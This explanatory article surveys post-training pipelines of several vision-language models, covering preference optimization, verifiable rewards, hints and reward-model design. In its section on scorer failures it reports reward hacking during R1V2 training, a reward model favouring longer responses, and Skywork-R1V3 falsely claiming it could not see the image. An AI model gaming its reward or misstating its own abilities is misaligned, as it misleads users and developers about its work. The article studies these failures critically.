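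### Checkable answers first, preferences later

*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, fine-tuned Keye-VL 1.5. Kuaishou started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then used mixed preference optimization (MPO) on pairs chosen with reward-model scores and human annotations. It then did more SFT on long reasoning, followed by group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) with verifiable rewards. A final GSPO stage trained the model on instructions, format and preferences.

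The last stage uses three kinds of scorer. Rules check the format and constraints such as required keywords. If there is a reference answer but no rule can compare it with the response, a multimodal model makes the comparison. The reward model scores only responses to tasks without a reference answer.

Kuaishou tested MPO after SFT with two dataset sizes. MPO raised the average on OpenCompass, a collection of multimodal benchmarks, from 67.2 to 69.3 with 15,000 samples and from 67.8 to 70.3 with 128,000. The score on the English version of MMBench fell slightly both times. Later stages reached higher averages, with 76.3 after the best SFT on long reasoning and 79.4 after online reinforcement learning, but they also used different data, so the methods can't be ranked from these figures.

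GRPO and GSPO get no training signal from a verifiable reward when every attempt at a problem fails. Keye-VL 1.5 failed all four attempts on 25.6% of about 8,000 training problems. Kuaishou therefore adds hints to its hardest problems, ranging from a mention of the main concept to the full solution, and trains on responses to the weakest hint that works. Adding only the weakest kind of hint cut the share of problems on which every attempt failed to 13.4%. Training with hints raised the OpenCompass average from 79.4 to 80.1.

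The preference stage is harder to assess. Kuaishou tested it on an earlier version of the model, where it improved results on every reported test of instruction following. But rules and a prompted model scored the instruction data, so these improvements provide little evidence about the reward model.

On 200 questions about videos, annotators rated Keye-VL 1.5 higher than the earlier version for correctness, by 0.57 points on a five-point scale, but lower on two aspects of style, fluency (by 0.24) and creativity (by 0.26). The preference stage was meant to improve style, among other things, but the two versions differ in many ways, so that stage may not have caused the declines.

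StepFun, another Chinese developer, followed a similar order for STEP3-VL-10B, released in January 2026. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes PPO with verifiable rewards for 600 iterations, then with preference rewards for 300. A further 500 iterations, again with verifiable rewards, trained the model to combine several attempts at a problem. The batch sizes suggest that the preference stage used less than a fifth of all sampled responses.

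In that stage, a generative reward model compares each response with one from a stronger model, reasons about the two and gives a score. A group of eight responses therefore needs eight comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. StepFun also penalises responses that mix languages or claim too much certainty, and it sets the reward to zero if a response invents a reference or link. The certainty penalty targets the bias that Leng and colleagues found in text reward models, which scored confident answers higher.

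Some of StepFun's verifiable rewards also go beyond simple rules. For general visual tasks, StepFun uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to check whether an answer matches the known one. The model can accept equivalent formulas that a text match would reject, and StepFun also uses it to penalise correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning. But it only processes text, so it can't check that reasoning against the photo. If a response miscounts both the bicycles and the missing wheels but still gets the right answer, the model can't use the photo to detect the mistakes.

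Skywork-R1V3 also uses a language model as a verifier, and accepts an answer if either the model or a rule-based check accepts it. This rejects fewer correct answers, but a wrong answer has to pass only one of the two checks. Because these verifiers compare a response with a known answer, they are harder for the policy to exploit than a preference reward, but exploitation is still possible.

### Failures that developers linked to their scorers

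In one run of R1V2's MPO stage, MMMU accuracy peaked at 73.6% after 750 iterations and fell to 68.9% by iteration 2,420. Chris and colleagues link the drop to reward hacking. They recommend raising a threshold that seems to control how clearly the reward model must prefer a response for that response to be used in training.

The run that declined had a threshold of 10. With a threshold of 15, the model reached 72.6% after 420 iterations. This is too early to show that the higher threshold prevents a decline, since the other run hadn't peaked by then. The reward model may not be the cause of the decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw similar declines on text when they trained with direct losses on a fixed dataset, without a reward model.

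Kuaishou found that its reward model preferred longer responses. The team finished the reward model's SFT with pairs in which the shorter response was better. It then trained the reward model with reinforcement learning, leaving out pairs whose responses differed greatly in length. The first step alone could have taught the reward model to prefer short responses instead.

Skywork-R1V3 was trained with a reward based on answers and format. In 47 of 900 responses to MMMU questions, its reasoning contained the false statement that it couldn't see the image. Accuracy was 51.1% on those questions and 77.3% on the rest, though the 47 questions may have been harder. The reward didn't directly discourage the statement, since a correct answer received the full reward with or without it.

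### From direct losses to online reinforcement learning

Alibaba's Qwen models show the clearest change in post-training between versions. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL with SFT and then DPO. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) instead lists three stages: SFT, training on a stronger model's text responses, and reinforcement learning, first for reasoning and then for general abilities.

Developers have converged on online reinforcement learning for reasoning, but some still use direct losses as well. Keye-VL 1.5 and InternVL3.5 both train with MPO before GSPO. MiMo-VL came out before either model and uses no direct loss, so the use of direct losses hasn't declined steadily over time.

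These choices are weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, partly because the developers build on one another's work. MiMo-VL uses an image encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, Keye-VL 1.5 started from a Qwen3 language model, and R1V3 started from an InternVL model. A method can therefore spread without each team testing the alternatives. Developers also seldom publish failed runs, so a team that tried online DPO and gave up on it might never mention it. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their multimodal post-training, and their methods could be quite different.

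Developers still commonly use learned preference rewards where no reference answer exists, as in open-ended conversation and questions of style. They also use them for safety. Xiaomi balanced its open-ended questions between helpfulness and harmlessness, and Kuaishou prompts a multimodal model to check responses for misinformation and offensive content.

Developers also use reward models to prepare training data. Alibaba used several to filter Qwen3-VL's SFT responses for correctness, clarity and proper use of the image. Kuaishou used its reward model to decide when a response from the trained policy should replace an existing answer in the SFT data. It then used the improved data to train a new starting model for the next round of reinforcement learning. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, this loop can reinforce the error from round to round, even though the reinforcement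 learning itself uses verifiable rewards.
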